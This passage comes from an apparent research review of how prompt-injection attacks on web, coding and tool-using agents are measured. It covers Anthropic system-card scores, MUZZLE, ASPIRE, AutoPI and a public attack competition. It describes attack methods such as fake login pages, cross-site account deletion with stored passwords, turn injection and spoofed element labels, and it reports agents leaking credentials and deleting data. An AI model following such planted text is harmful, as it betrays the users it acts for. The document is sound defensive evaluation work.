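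Saban describes the result both as a ceiling on what such an attacker can achieve within the budget and as the floor for attackers that use reinforcement learning. "Floor" is the better description, since a stronger attacker could do better, but a floor of zero gives no information. Saban also argues that the search would have supported the explanation whether it succeeded or failed. A success would have shown that optimised text works, and Saban treats the failure as a stronger version of the same conclusion. Because neither outcome could count against the explanation, the search can't do much to support it. Saban acknowledges that AutoInject's trained model, or an attacker with more attempts, might succeed.

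The older results don't fit the explanation well either. WASP and RedTeamCUA used handwritten templates, yet RedTeamCUA's templates worked in most of 50 selected cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. RL-Hammer used reinforcement learning, but its 98% success rate on GPT-4o comes from a short tool-calling test, and some of its wording was simply polite.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that wording matters a great deal on recent models. In desktop tests by Xiong and colleagues, RedTeamCUA's template almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but SIR's rewritten comments still succeeded when given up to ten attempts. SIR used an ordinary language model with no extra training, so an attacker doesn't need reinforcement learning to find wording that works.

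Saban also tested coding agents by hiding handwritten attacks in skill files, which contain instructions that a user loads for a task. The best attack succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Resistance in a browser is therefore a poor predictor of resistance elsewhere, although a file the user chose to load warrants more trust than a stranger's comment.

### When the target and the attack text are both gone

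Repeating an attack requires the model it was tested on and the text used. Saban checked whether both were still available for six papers, on RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE and an attack with pop-ups. For four of them, Saban reports that the target model has been retired and the researchers never released the optimised text.

If only the attack text is missing, another researcher can write a similar attack and run it on the original model, but a low score may just mean that the new wording is worse. If only the original model is missing, the researcher can test the old text on current models but can't check the published rate. If both are missing, a low score on a new model could come from a more robust model or a weaker attack, and the researcher can't run the original attack on the original model to find out which.

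Saban's own attack success rates of zero have this problem. Saban originally planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both WASP and RL-Hammer had attacked, but Anthropic retired the model before Saban could test it. If the handwritten imitations had worked on that model, their failure on Sonnet 4.6 would have been good evidence of hardening.

The count of four papers is hard to confirm. Saban's table doesn't identify them, and only WASP has a plain "no" for both the model and the text. TRAP and MUZZLE have both available and retired targets, and Saban notes in the appendix that RedTeamCUA's targets were still available. Even WASP is a doubtful example of missing text, because Chow and colleagues ran its 84 cases on new models in 2026, and IPI-proxy's library includes WASP's strings. However, nobody can check WASP's original rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that model is no longer available.

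Adaptive attacks are harder to preserve than fixed suites. Other researchers can check successful payloads if they are published, but repeating the search requires the attack program, its settings and the attack model. SIR used Grok-4.3, a commercial model, to generate its attacks, so withdrawal of Grok-4.3 could prevent an exact replication even if the target remained available. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red. Saban recommends that researchers release either the optimised text or the attack model.

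### Anthropic's changing browser test

Anthropic publishes browser results in the system cards that accompany its new models. Saban cites the Sonnet 4.6 card as evidence that recent training has made browser attacks much less effective. For that card, Anthropic gave an automated attacker ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios, so the main figures are ASR@10.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
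|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken, standard thinking | 49.36% | 1.29% |
| Scenarios broken, extended thinking | 54.24% | 1.29% |
| Attempts that succeeded, standard thinking | 16.23% | 0.29% |
| Scenarios broken, standard thinking, updated safeguards | 2.06% | 0.51% |

The fall from 49.36% to 1.29% that Saban quotes is therefore correct. It represents a drop from 192 broken scenarios to five for the models without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. With the updated safeguards, the number fell from eight to two, so safeguards could make up for most of Sonnet 4.5's weakness in this test without a new model.

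Anthropic calls this attacker adaptive, and its 2025 post on its browser extension describes an attacker that tries and combines techniques known to be effective. That sounds more like AutoPI's sweep through a catalogue than a search based on analyzing each refusal. The post's figures also use different units from the card's. They give the share of encountered attacks that succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts per environment.

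By May 2026, the automated test had almost stopped finding weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers, who developed new attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments. It selected 129 environments, excluded them from the tested models' training, and allowed ten attempts in each. A program in each environment checked whether the attack succeeded. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that the new attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 76.0% of the environments with extended thinking and 76.7% without it.

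The same model had scored 1.29% in the earlier test. Its safeguards also performed far worse against the new attacks, which broke 30.2% of environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off, compared with 0.51% of scenarios in the earlier test.

Anthropic changed the environments as well as the attacks, so the new wording may not account for the whole increase. The 129 environments are also a curated set with strong attacks, so 76.0% is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.6 would fail on an ordinary malicious page. But the result shows that the 1.29% depended heavily on the attacker and the setting. Adaptive attacks still succeeded far more often than fixed ones on this model. Saban's handwritten templates succeeded only once, in the faulty banking task, while attacks that people had refined against a related model worked in about three quarters of the environments.

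In Anthropic's coding tests, Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per goal. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version on older models, including Sonnet 4.6, and that version achieved 90.0% of its goals. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which made the test easier. Anthropic warns against comparing these results with those in earlier cards because the attacker had changed.

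### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports browser results for three newer models. The table combines them with the May results, and all the models used extended thinking. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 has identical scores in both cards, so the attacks were presumably the same. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection, combines detectors for injected instructions in what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

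| Model | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken, May safeguards | Environments broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 40.0% | 12.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 31.5% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 55.0% | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.0% | 5.9% | 6.2% | – |
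| Claude Opus 5 | 8.5% | 3.7% | – | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.0% | 0.9% | – | 0% |

Newer models aren't always more robust. The attacks broke about four times as many environments on Mythos 5 as on the earlier Mythos Preview. Extended thinking can help or hurt, depending on the setting. It raised the share of environments broken on Opus 4.8 from 46.5% to 62.8%, but in the May coding test it lowered the share of goals Shade achieved on the same model from 95.0% to 57.5%.

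The optimism in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zeros in the last column, which are for Opus 5 with auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments with extended thinking and 15 without it. Even if the environments are independent and representative, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%.

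A more important limit is that the red-teamers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so they were a fixed attack suite for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic nevertheless presents the results as a test against adaptive attackers. It reports no attempt to revise the browser attacks after they failed against Opus 5 or auto mode. Sonnet 4.6 had also looked almost immune until it faced new attacks.

Opus 5 still resisted most of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.7, so a real attacker who reused them would have had little success. Anthropic also notes that its tests deliberately favor the attacker. An attacker on the open web usually doesn't know the agent's exact setup and risks detection with each new attempt.

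Anthropic's desktop tests give some idea of how the newer models do against Shade, an attacker that practises on the test cases. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 cases, with no safeguards on the target. It broke one case on Opus 5. On Sonnet 5 it broke four with extended thinking and seven without, and 6.0% of its attempts succeeded without extended thinking, compared with 1.0% in the browser test. Desktop cases may be harder to defend, but Sonnet 5's browser score, which was the best in that test, may also partly reflect the red-teamers having developed their attacks for a different model.

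Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so these July results don't describe its newest models.

### Other developers and outside testers

OpenAI's published scores are hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reports a single injection score of 0.963 in the GPT-5.5 system card, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 (higher is better). The score measures resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, so it doesn't cover browsing or adaptive attacks. OpenAI's later scores of above 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol do include browsing, but they come from different environments than Anthropic's.

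In May 2026, Gray Swan ran a one-week competition with prizes, in which experts attacked several developers' models on the same 12 scenarios without knowing which models they were facing. Four of the scenarios were in a browser. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other developers and fell between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models ran without product safeguards, while the other developers' models ran as sold, with any protection they had.

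The competition was adaptive, since people could change their attacks after seeing the model's responses, but its success rate is hard to interpret. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so the rate partly depends on how many failed attempts people made before they succeeded or gave up. The equivalent competition for Opus 5 hadn't started when Anthropic published that model's card.

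Gray Swan's newer benchmark gives clearer numbers but doesn't cover browser use as a separate category. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. It has 28 scenarios for coding, desktop and tool-using agents, and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The attacks were fixed before the test, so the ranking could change if an attacker adapted to each model.

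Academic researchers have tested a few recent models with adaptive attacks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely clicked on ANGLER's pop-ups, but SIR still succeeded in about a quarter of its desktop cases against Opus 4.8.

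## Which weaknesses each approach finds

An attack success rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. To fix the agent, a developer needs to know which sites, goals and kinds of wording cause the failures. Static suites can provide this information for weaknesses their designers anticipated. Adaptive attackers have found other weaknesses, but most stop once they find an attack that works, which can leave many kinds of attack untested.

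### Known weaknesses, tested one at a time

Each of Saban's templates used a known trick, so it was clear that false notices of a finished task stopped older models. RedTeamCUA's fixed goals also made it clear that agents leaked files through the chat service. A developer could start work on either problem immediately, then rerun the same cases to see whether the change had helped.

Adaptive attackers make it harder to identify why an attack succeeded. Between a failed attempt and a successful one, the attacker may have changed the text's tone, length and location, and the reason it gives for the request. The developer has a working payload but needs further tests to learn which change mattered.

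A fixed suite can only reveal weaknesses that its attacks test for. Damianakis and Psounis report that common benchmarks for agents' defences cover only two to four of the six classes of injection in their taxonomy, PIAtlas. False sources, disguised text and social pressure were far more common in attacks against a live defence than they are in collections of handwritten attacks.

They express the effect of such gaps as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attack from class c, let C be the set of all classes, and let S be the classes that a suite covers. Then

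min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C.

Leaving a class of attacks out of a suite can make the agent's worst result look better but never worse, because its worst result within the suite is always at least as good as its worst result overall. The score for most suites is an average across their attacks, which can hide poor results on one class even when the suite includes it.

### From one site to another

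MUZZLE's most unusual attacks began on one site and caused harm on another. In one scenario, the user wanted the agent to browse classified ads and ask about an item, while the attacker wanted it to delete a table of orders from a company database. In the other, the user wanted the agent to reply to issues in a code repository, while the attacker wanted it to delete the user's forum account.

The agent wasn't already logged in on the second site, because The Zoo keeps logins separate by default. But it had the user's stored passwords, so it signed in and carried out the attacker's instructions. In the database scenario, the payload diverted GPT-4o in all five runs, and the agent deleted the table in two. In the forum scenario, it diverted the agent in four runs, and the agent deleted the account in one.

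All three completed attacks depended on retries. After the first attempt, MUZZLE had diverted the agent in eight of the ten runs but hadn't completed any attacks. The first two successes against the database came on the third and sixth attempts. A test that tried each payload only once would have recorded an end-to-end success rate of zero for this kind of attack.

Syros and colleagues present these crossings as a new class of attack, but they chose the goals, which already called for attacking a second site. MUZZLE found where to plant the text and how to get the agent to that site. The Zoo's shared network, which WASP's separate sites lack, also helped make the crossings possible. Now that the route is known, a tester could add a fixed version to a suite with connected sites. RedTeamCUA already uses a fixed template for attacks that cross from a web page to the user's own computer.

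### A fake verification page

On the forum, one of MUZZLE's attack goals was to steal the user's login details. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hesitated when the payload contained an open request for them. MUZZLE then described the request as a verification step needed to finish the user's task and directed the agent to the attacker's fake login page, where the agent entered the username and password.

This goal succeeded in four of five runs with GPT-4o, three of them on the first attempt, making it the most successful goal in the main experiment. It also succeeded in three of five runs with GPT-4.1 and three of five with Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows how often a diverted agent completed each of the three forum goals.

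| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's account | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Post a scam link | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Steal the login details | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Every agent that started the login theft finished it. GPT-4o usually abandoned the account deletion partway through, and on the code-hosting site it often stopped when a payload used words such as "delete", "purge" or "drop". Syros and colleagues suggest that the model reconsiders late when an action is irreversible. The login theft may not have triggered this check because typing a password into a login page is a normal part of many tasks. If so, an agent that has learned to pause before destructive actions still has a serious weakness, and a suite of mostly destructive goals wouldn't reveal it.

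### Agents that recover and agents that don't

GPT-4o failed to finish 5 of the 12 forum attacks it started, while the other two models finished all 19 they started. If the runs are independent, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between individual goals are less certain because each is based on at most five runs.

The scaffold also affected recovery. On the code-hosting site, MUZZLE diverted GPT-4o in 11 of 15 runs with BrowserUse and 9 with Agent-E, but Agent-E completed more than twice as many attacks. A tester who counted only diversions would therefore rate Agent-E slightly safer, even though it looks much less safe when measured by completed attacks.

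Some of that difference could come from skill, since Agent-E was also better at navigating the site and completed the long webhook form once. Syros and colleagues don't use MUZZLE's practice runs of each goal to adjust for this. There were also so few runs that the difference could be due to chance.

A fixed suite can also measure recovery if it reports both partial and end-to-end success. It might compare agents more fairly, because every agent would read the same text. MUZZLE generated its payloads separately for each target, so a model may have completed more attacks only because its payloads were more convincing.

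### Letting the attacker choose the goal

MUZZLE still needs a person to specify the attacker's goal. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses the goal. The paper tests it on tool-using agents in the AgentDojo and AgentDyn environments, so the results don't apply directly to browser agents.

ASPIRE first reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and data sources. It then graphs the routes planted text could take, from a place where an outsider can write, through the tool that reads it and the agent's planning, to a tool that does something harmful. Each test combines a consequence, an injection method and an environment. A separate step writes the payload and an innocent user request that would lead the agent to encounter it.

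After each test, ASPIRE updates the links in the graph. In one example, the agent read a planted calendar entry in all four tests and sent the attacker's email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and a route into the agent's long-term memory was still untested. This record is more useful to a developer than a 50% success rate because it shows where each failed attack stopped.

Some of the weaknesses ASPIRE found would be hard to anticipate. In a code-hosting environment, planted text led the agent to register the attacker's access key as if it belonged to an automated build system. This gave the attacker lasting write access to the user's private repositories. In a Slack environment, it put the payload in a channel's title. The channel contained no messages, but the agent read the title and invited outsiders to the workspace.

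He et al. report that 52.4% of ASPIRE's tests succeeded on AgentDojo and 37.8% on AgentDyn, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both target and attack model. Three other automated attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. The comparison is unfair to them because they had to pursue the benchmarks' goals under the benchmarks' user requests. ASPIRE could select goals that the agent was more likely to carry out and write user requests that made the attack easier, such as asking the agent to handle any follow-ups in a calendar. An attacker on the web can't choose what the user asks, though users do make requests like that.

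### When a higher success rate finds fewer weaknesses

ASPIRE uses two language models to propose tests. One explores routes, goals and environments that earlier tests haven't confirmed. The other refines promising tests and checks whether they work elsewhere. He et al. ran each model alone and then both together. They counted each combination of consequence, method and environment with at least one success as a unique vulnerability.

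| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refining only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the first two searches, the one with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The experiment's design made this likely, because the refining search could work only on candidates from ASPIRE's initial analysis. The vulnerability count also depends on how finely the categories divide the attacks. A trick that works in both a calendar and a mailbox counts twice, although one fix might deal with both.

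Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by breadth. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked to find actions that don't depend on it, lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 51.0%. PI-Guard, a trained detector, lowered it to 42.0%. Yet according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite ASPIRE's results, MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12.5%. Neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

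He and colleagues also measure how evenly the successes are spread. If a share p(k) of the vulnerabilities falls into category k, out of K categories, the measure is

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k) / ln K.

The score equals 1 when every category has the same number and 0 when one category has them all. For consequences, it was 0.903 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attack model and 0.593 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose tests repeated a few kinds of harm. On AgentDyn, however, the smaller model's tests succeeded more often, at 42.3% compared with 37.8% for the larger model's.

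### How many techniques each attacker used

Damianakis and Psounis compare the breadth of several attackers on AgentDojo, where agents call tools rather than drive a browser. Their measure, technique coverage, is the share of PIAtlas's 34 techniques that appear in at least one successful payload. They labelled each attacker's first successful payload in each scenario.

Attackers with more successes have more chances to show a new technique, so the last column of the table gives the average number of techniques in random samples of 98 successes per attacker. The target is Qwen3.6-35B, and AutoDojo ran on only three of the four environments.

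| Attack | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoPI, refining the template | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |

The fixed template scores five because its one text combines five techniques. A suite with many different templates would cover more, so the gap between this row and the others exaggerates the difference between fixed and adaptive testing.

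The attack model from *Climbing the Hill* had the highest success rate, about twice that of AutoPI's sweep with refinement, but it covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful payloads included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most-used techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. In AutoPI's sweep with refinement, no technique appeared in more than 72% of successes.

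The narrow attacker is the better choice for a developer who only wants to know whether an agent can be broken. But if the developer then taught the agent to distrust claims of authority, that attacker's success rate might fall sharply while other weaknesses remained. AutoPI broke some scenarios by writing the instruction in French, making the harmful action part of a story, or telling the agent to refuse first and then comply. None of the other three attackers succeeded by switching language or using fiction.

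AutoPI's sweep with refinement was the broadest search, but it never succeeded by breaking text into fragments, rewording it or appealing to emotion. Each of these techniques worked for at least one other attacker. Six techniques worked only for AutoPI. Together, the attackers' successful payloads used all 34 techniques, but no single attacker's used more than 31.

AutoPI also stops at its first success in each scenario, so techniques late in its order are tried less often. Adding combinations of sub-techniques would quickly become impractical, since there are 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. At ANGLER's average of 94 seconds per run, trying every pair once on a web agent in a single scenario would take more than nine days.

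Coverage is much harder to measure on a robust model because few attacks succeed. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep with refinement covered nine techniques, the *Climbing the Hill* model covered seven, and AutoDojo covered one, but each attacker had only four to six successes. AutoDojo's four successes all used the same payload, which stated the attacker's goal as an undisguised command.

### Is AutoPI marking its own work?

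Damianakis and Psounis created both AutoPI and the PIAtlas taxonomy. AutoPI takes its attack techniques from PIAtlas, and its coverage score counts techniques in PIAtlas. AutoPI could therefore score well because the score uses the same categories it does, even if its payloads were no more varied than those of other attackers.

The labelling did not take into account which technique AutoPI had been trying to use. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each payload in three independent calls, without knowing which attacker had written it, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Of 132 scenarios that the sweep broke, 73% had a payload whose labels included the sub-technique AutoPI intended, so the labels don't simply repeat AutoPI's instructions.

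AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when the two are compared on equal samples of 98 successes. The remaining lead can't come from AutoPI having more successes. The lead is larger on scenarios that the fixed template couldn't break, at 26.0 techniques to 20.8.

They also compared the payloads without using the taxonomy. Two embedding models each turned the texts into lists of numbers, with the attacker's goal and any names masked, so that texts built in similar ways should lie close together. Across all the broken scenarios, AutoPI's and PIMiner's payloads were almost equally varied under one model, with average distances of 0.47 and 0.45, while PIMiner's were more varied under the other. On the scenarios the template hadn't broken, AutoPI's payloads were more varied under both models.

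The order reversed on IPI Arena. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques, the *Climbing the Hill* model 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8, mainly because each of PIMiner's long payloads used about five techniques, while each of AutoPI's used fewer than two. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo when Damianakis and Psounis cut the samples there to eight successes.

Apart from the small samples, the measure itself is a problem because it credits a payload that combines five techniques with all five, even if only one made the attack succeed. AutoPI's shorter payloads give clearer evidence about individual techniques, but they still carry about two sub-technique labels on average. To find out which techniques cause failures, a tester would have to remove them from successful payloads one at a time.

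The evidence for AutoPI's breadth is therefore good on AgentDojo, where it has hundreds of successes, but weak on IPI Arena and Claude Haiku 5.5. Whether or not AutoPI ranks first for breadth, the most successful attacker was among the narrowest by the taxonomy, and its payloads were less varied than PIMiner's according to both embedding models.

### Google's one-technique attacker

Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash give a more direct example of a general attacker missing a weakness. With 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of a set of tool-using scenarios. An attacker limited to turn injection, in which planted text imitates the start of a new message in the conversation, broke 64% of the same scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis cite these figures from Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a later model.

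The general attacker could presumably have used turn injection too, and it should have done about as well if it had concentrated on that technique from the start. It probably used too many attempts on other techniques or never developed this one properly. Its failure in a scenario therefore didn't show that the model could resist every technique the attacker might have used.

A tester can give each class of technique its own attacker and budget, then report the results separately. AutoPI's sweep is a smaller-scale version of this, but it gives each sub-technique at most four attempts per scenario, so a technique that needs dozens of attempts could still look harmless.

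Google has also changed how it rewards its automated attacker. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked, so Google rewards its attacker for new ways of manipulating the model rather than for new wordings. This distinction matters because RL-Hammer's attack model earned its variety rewards through superficial edits. But Google hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't judge how broad the search was.

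Even a long report can leave readers unsure what its scores mean. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the 217-page report, thezvi calls the new model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that he often had no way to tell what the report's scores meant.

Using several search methods can also reduce the risk that every attack misses the same weaknesses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a framework with more than one attacker. Its version of TAP learns only from the target's text output, while other methods can use more information. These attackers still search mainly for text that will make the model misbehave, so they may all tend to overlook faults in the software around it.

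### Flaws in the browser around the model

Some weaknesses come from how a product connects the model to the browser, and people have found such flaws by studying shipped products. For example, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes predictable element labels that let planted text misdirect the clicks of three browser agents.

Ordinary injection tests are likely to miss this flaw because the planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. WASP's templates tell the agent what to do, and AutoPI prompts its attack model to state the attacker's goal directly in every payload. AutoPI also can't change how the browser presents the page. Training a model to ignore untrusted instructions may not help either, since the model treats the planted text as the browser's description of the page. Random labels, which ChatGPT Atlas used, stopped the attack without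 any change to the model.

Another design problem is that a web agent can carry information between sites. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one site from reading data on another. The policy protects a user from a malicious page's code, but an agent doesn't need code to read a page on one site, open another and type what it has read, just as the user could.

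MUZZLE's database attack was possible because the agent had a password it didn't need for browsing classified ads. A model that resisted more payloads would have made the attack less likely to succeed, but withholding the password would have blocked this route regardless of the payload.

Neither type of test reliably leads a developer to that fix. A fixed suite shows whether a template succeeded, and an adaptive attacker usually adds a successful payload and a record of the run. Someone still has to read the record and ask why the agent had the password. Syros and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, and cleaning untrusted text before the agent reads it.

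A test also can't find flaws in features it leaves out. MUZZLE's two scaffolds had no dedicated defence, and AutoPI and ASPIRE used simulated tools. A commercial browser may add saved passwords, browsing history, access to local files and its own confirmation prompts. Each can introduce a flaw, and the prompts can also stop an attack that works in a simulation. Results from these systems therefore can't show how a particular commercial browser would behave.

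Human testers can examine those features together and follow up on something odd even if nobody has defined it as an attack. Google uses specialised teams to simulate attacks on its Workspace products and also looks for new kinds of attack through external programmes. Testers don't have time to repeat hundreds of cases after every update, so their findings are most useful when developers turn them into automated tests.

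Fixing a flaw also depends on someone taking responsibility for it. Syros and colleagues reported their attacks to the developers of the BrowserUse and Agent-E scaffolds. They didn't report them to OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models they had used, because both companies had already studied prompt injection publicly. As of June 16, 2026, neither team of developers had replied, and the issues remained open.

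## Reusing discovered attacks on other models, in tests and in training

Once an adaptive attacker has found a payload that works, a tester can save it and run it on the agent's next version or on a different agent. A replay takes one run instead of a whole search, and every agent faces the same text. But the saved payload no longer adapts to its target, so it becomes part of a static attack suite. Anthropic's browser scores for Claude Opus 5 came from replaying attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7.

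To repeat an attack on a web agent, the tester needs the attack text, the user's request, the injection surface, the state of the site and the version of the scaffold. If a new scaffold shows the model less of each page, it may cut off the comment containing the payload, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model resisted the attack. MUZZLE checks whether the model received the payload, and this check would be just as useful in a replay.

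### A public competition

The best evidence on replayed attacks comes from a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The competition's 41 scenarios became the benchmark IPI Arena. Eighteen use tool-calling agents, 15 coding agents and eight computer-use agents.

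Each scenario started partway through a conversation, just as the agent read the text the attacker controlled. Participants could see that conversation and the harmful action they had to cause. They could try a payload, read the agent's response and revise it, so the competition was adaptive. In most scenarios they also had to get the agent to hide the attack from the user in its final reply.

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Through repeated attempts, participants broke 13 of 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini, excluding four pilot scenarios. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. A set of attacks saved at the end is therefore only a sample of what would have worked.

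The computer-use scenarios are the closest to web agents. The agent works from screenshots of simple web pages, such as a booking system or a moderation dashboard, with the payload in a place such as a sidebar or an advertisement. Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. These averages cover different sets of models because three of the 13 couldn't read images and so skipped the computer-use scenarios. Contrary to the overall pattern, attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% compared with 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% compared with 0.6%).

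### Which attacks transferred

Dziemian and colleagues saved at most nine successful attacks for each model-scenario pair, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, leaving out computer-use attacks for models that couldn't read images. Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

| Model the attacks had broken | Saved attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
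|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

One explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in how strong an attack it takes to break them. An attack that breaks Opus 4.5 would then usually break Qwen too, while most attacks that break Qwen would be only just strong enough to do so. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because between 19% and 56% of the attacks found on Opus 4.5 failed on each of the weaker models.

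The scenarios may also explain some of the pattern. All the attacks from Opus 4.5 come from the minority of scenarios in which any participant broke it, and those may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario would help separate attack strength from scenario ease. Participants could also carry a successful idea from one model to another, so some saved attacks had in effect already transferred before the test. The rates in the table's first row are imprecise because there are only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5.

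Some attacks transferred between scenarios as well as models. The largest group of near-identical texts had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All of them came from one participant and presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. But the most successful strategies varied across the three settings, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one setting. A payload that works on a tool-using agent may therefore be a poor starting point for attacking a browser.

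Attacks seem to transfer more easily between tasks than between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that the agent's input already contains much of what an attack needs, such as the available tools and the format for calling them. A general payload only has to get the model to use that information for the attacker's goal. But attacks developed on small open models rarely worked on GPT-5, so an attacker who can't query the real target is at a serious disadvantage.

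### How the choice of attacks changes the score

The full set of saved attacks succeeded in 53% of cases on Qwen3 VL 235B and in 2.5%, or about 67 cases, on Claude Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked on it again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67 successes. Without those 44 attacks, the success rate on Opus 4.5 would have been at most about 1.7%.

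A suite built by attacking one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. The 276 attacks found against Qwen would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although participants broke Opus 4.5 in more than a third of the main scenarios. The full set has the same bias to a lesser degree, because more of its attacks were found against weaker models, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5.

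A new model has an advantage too, because none of the saved attacks was developed against it. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding the 344 attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro would make the comparison fairer, but even if all 344 had worked on it again, the rest would still have succeeded about 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more robust to this set, though the result doesn't show how it would have fared against participants attacking it directly.

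Saved attacks also fail on the models they originally broke. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time and the tester saves it after one success, the expected success rate of the saved attacks on a second run is

E[p²] / E[p],

where the averages cover all the attacks tried. Suppose one attack in ten works 80% of the time and the rest work 5% of the time. A single run of each saves 12.5% of the attacks, and only 53% of those work on the second run. A developer who trained the model between the runs could mistake this drop for an improvement.

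### Two uses of IPI Arena

Gray Swan published IPI Arena's scenarios and scoring software but held back most of the attack text. The public can download 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and were chosen because they failed on every closed model in the test. This limits misuse but makes the 95 attacks a poor test for closed models. Gray Swan offers to run the full set on request. It has given all the data to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and given participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open models.

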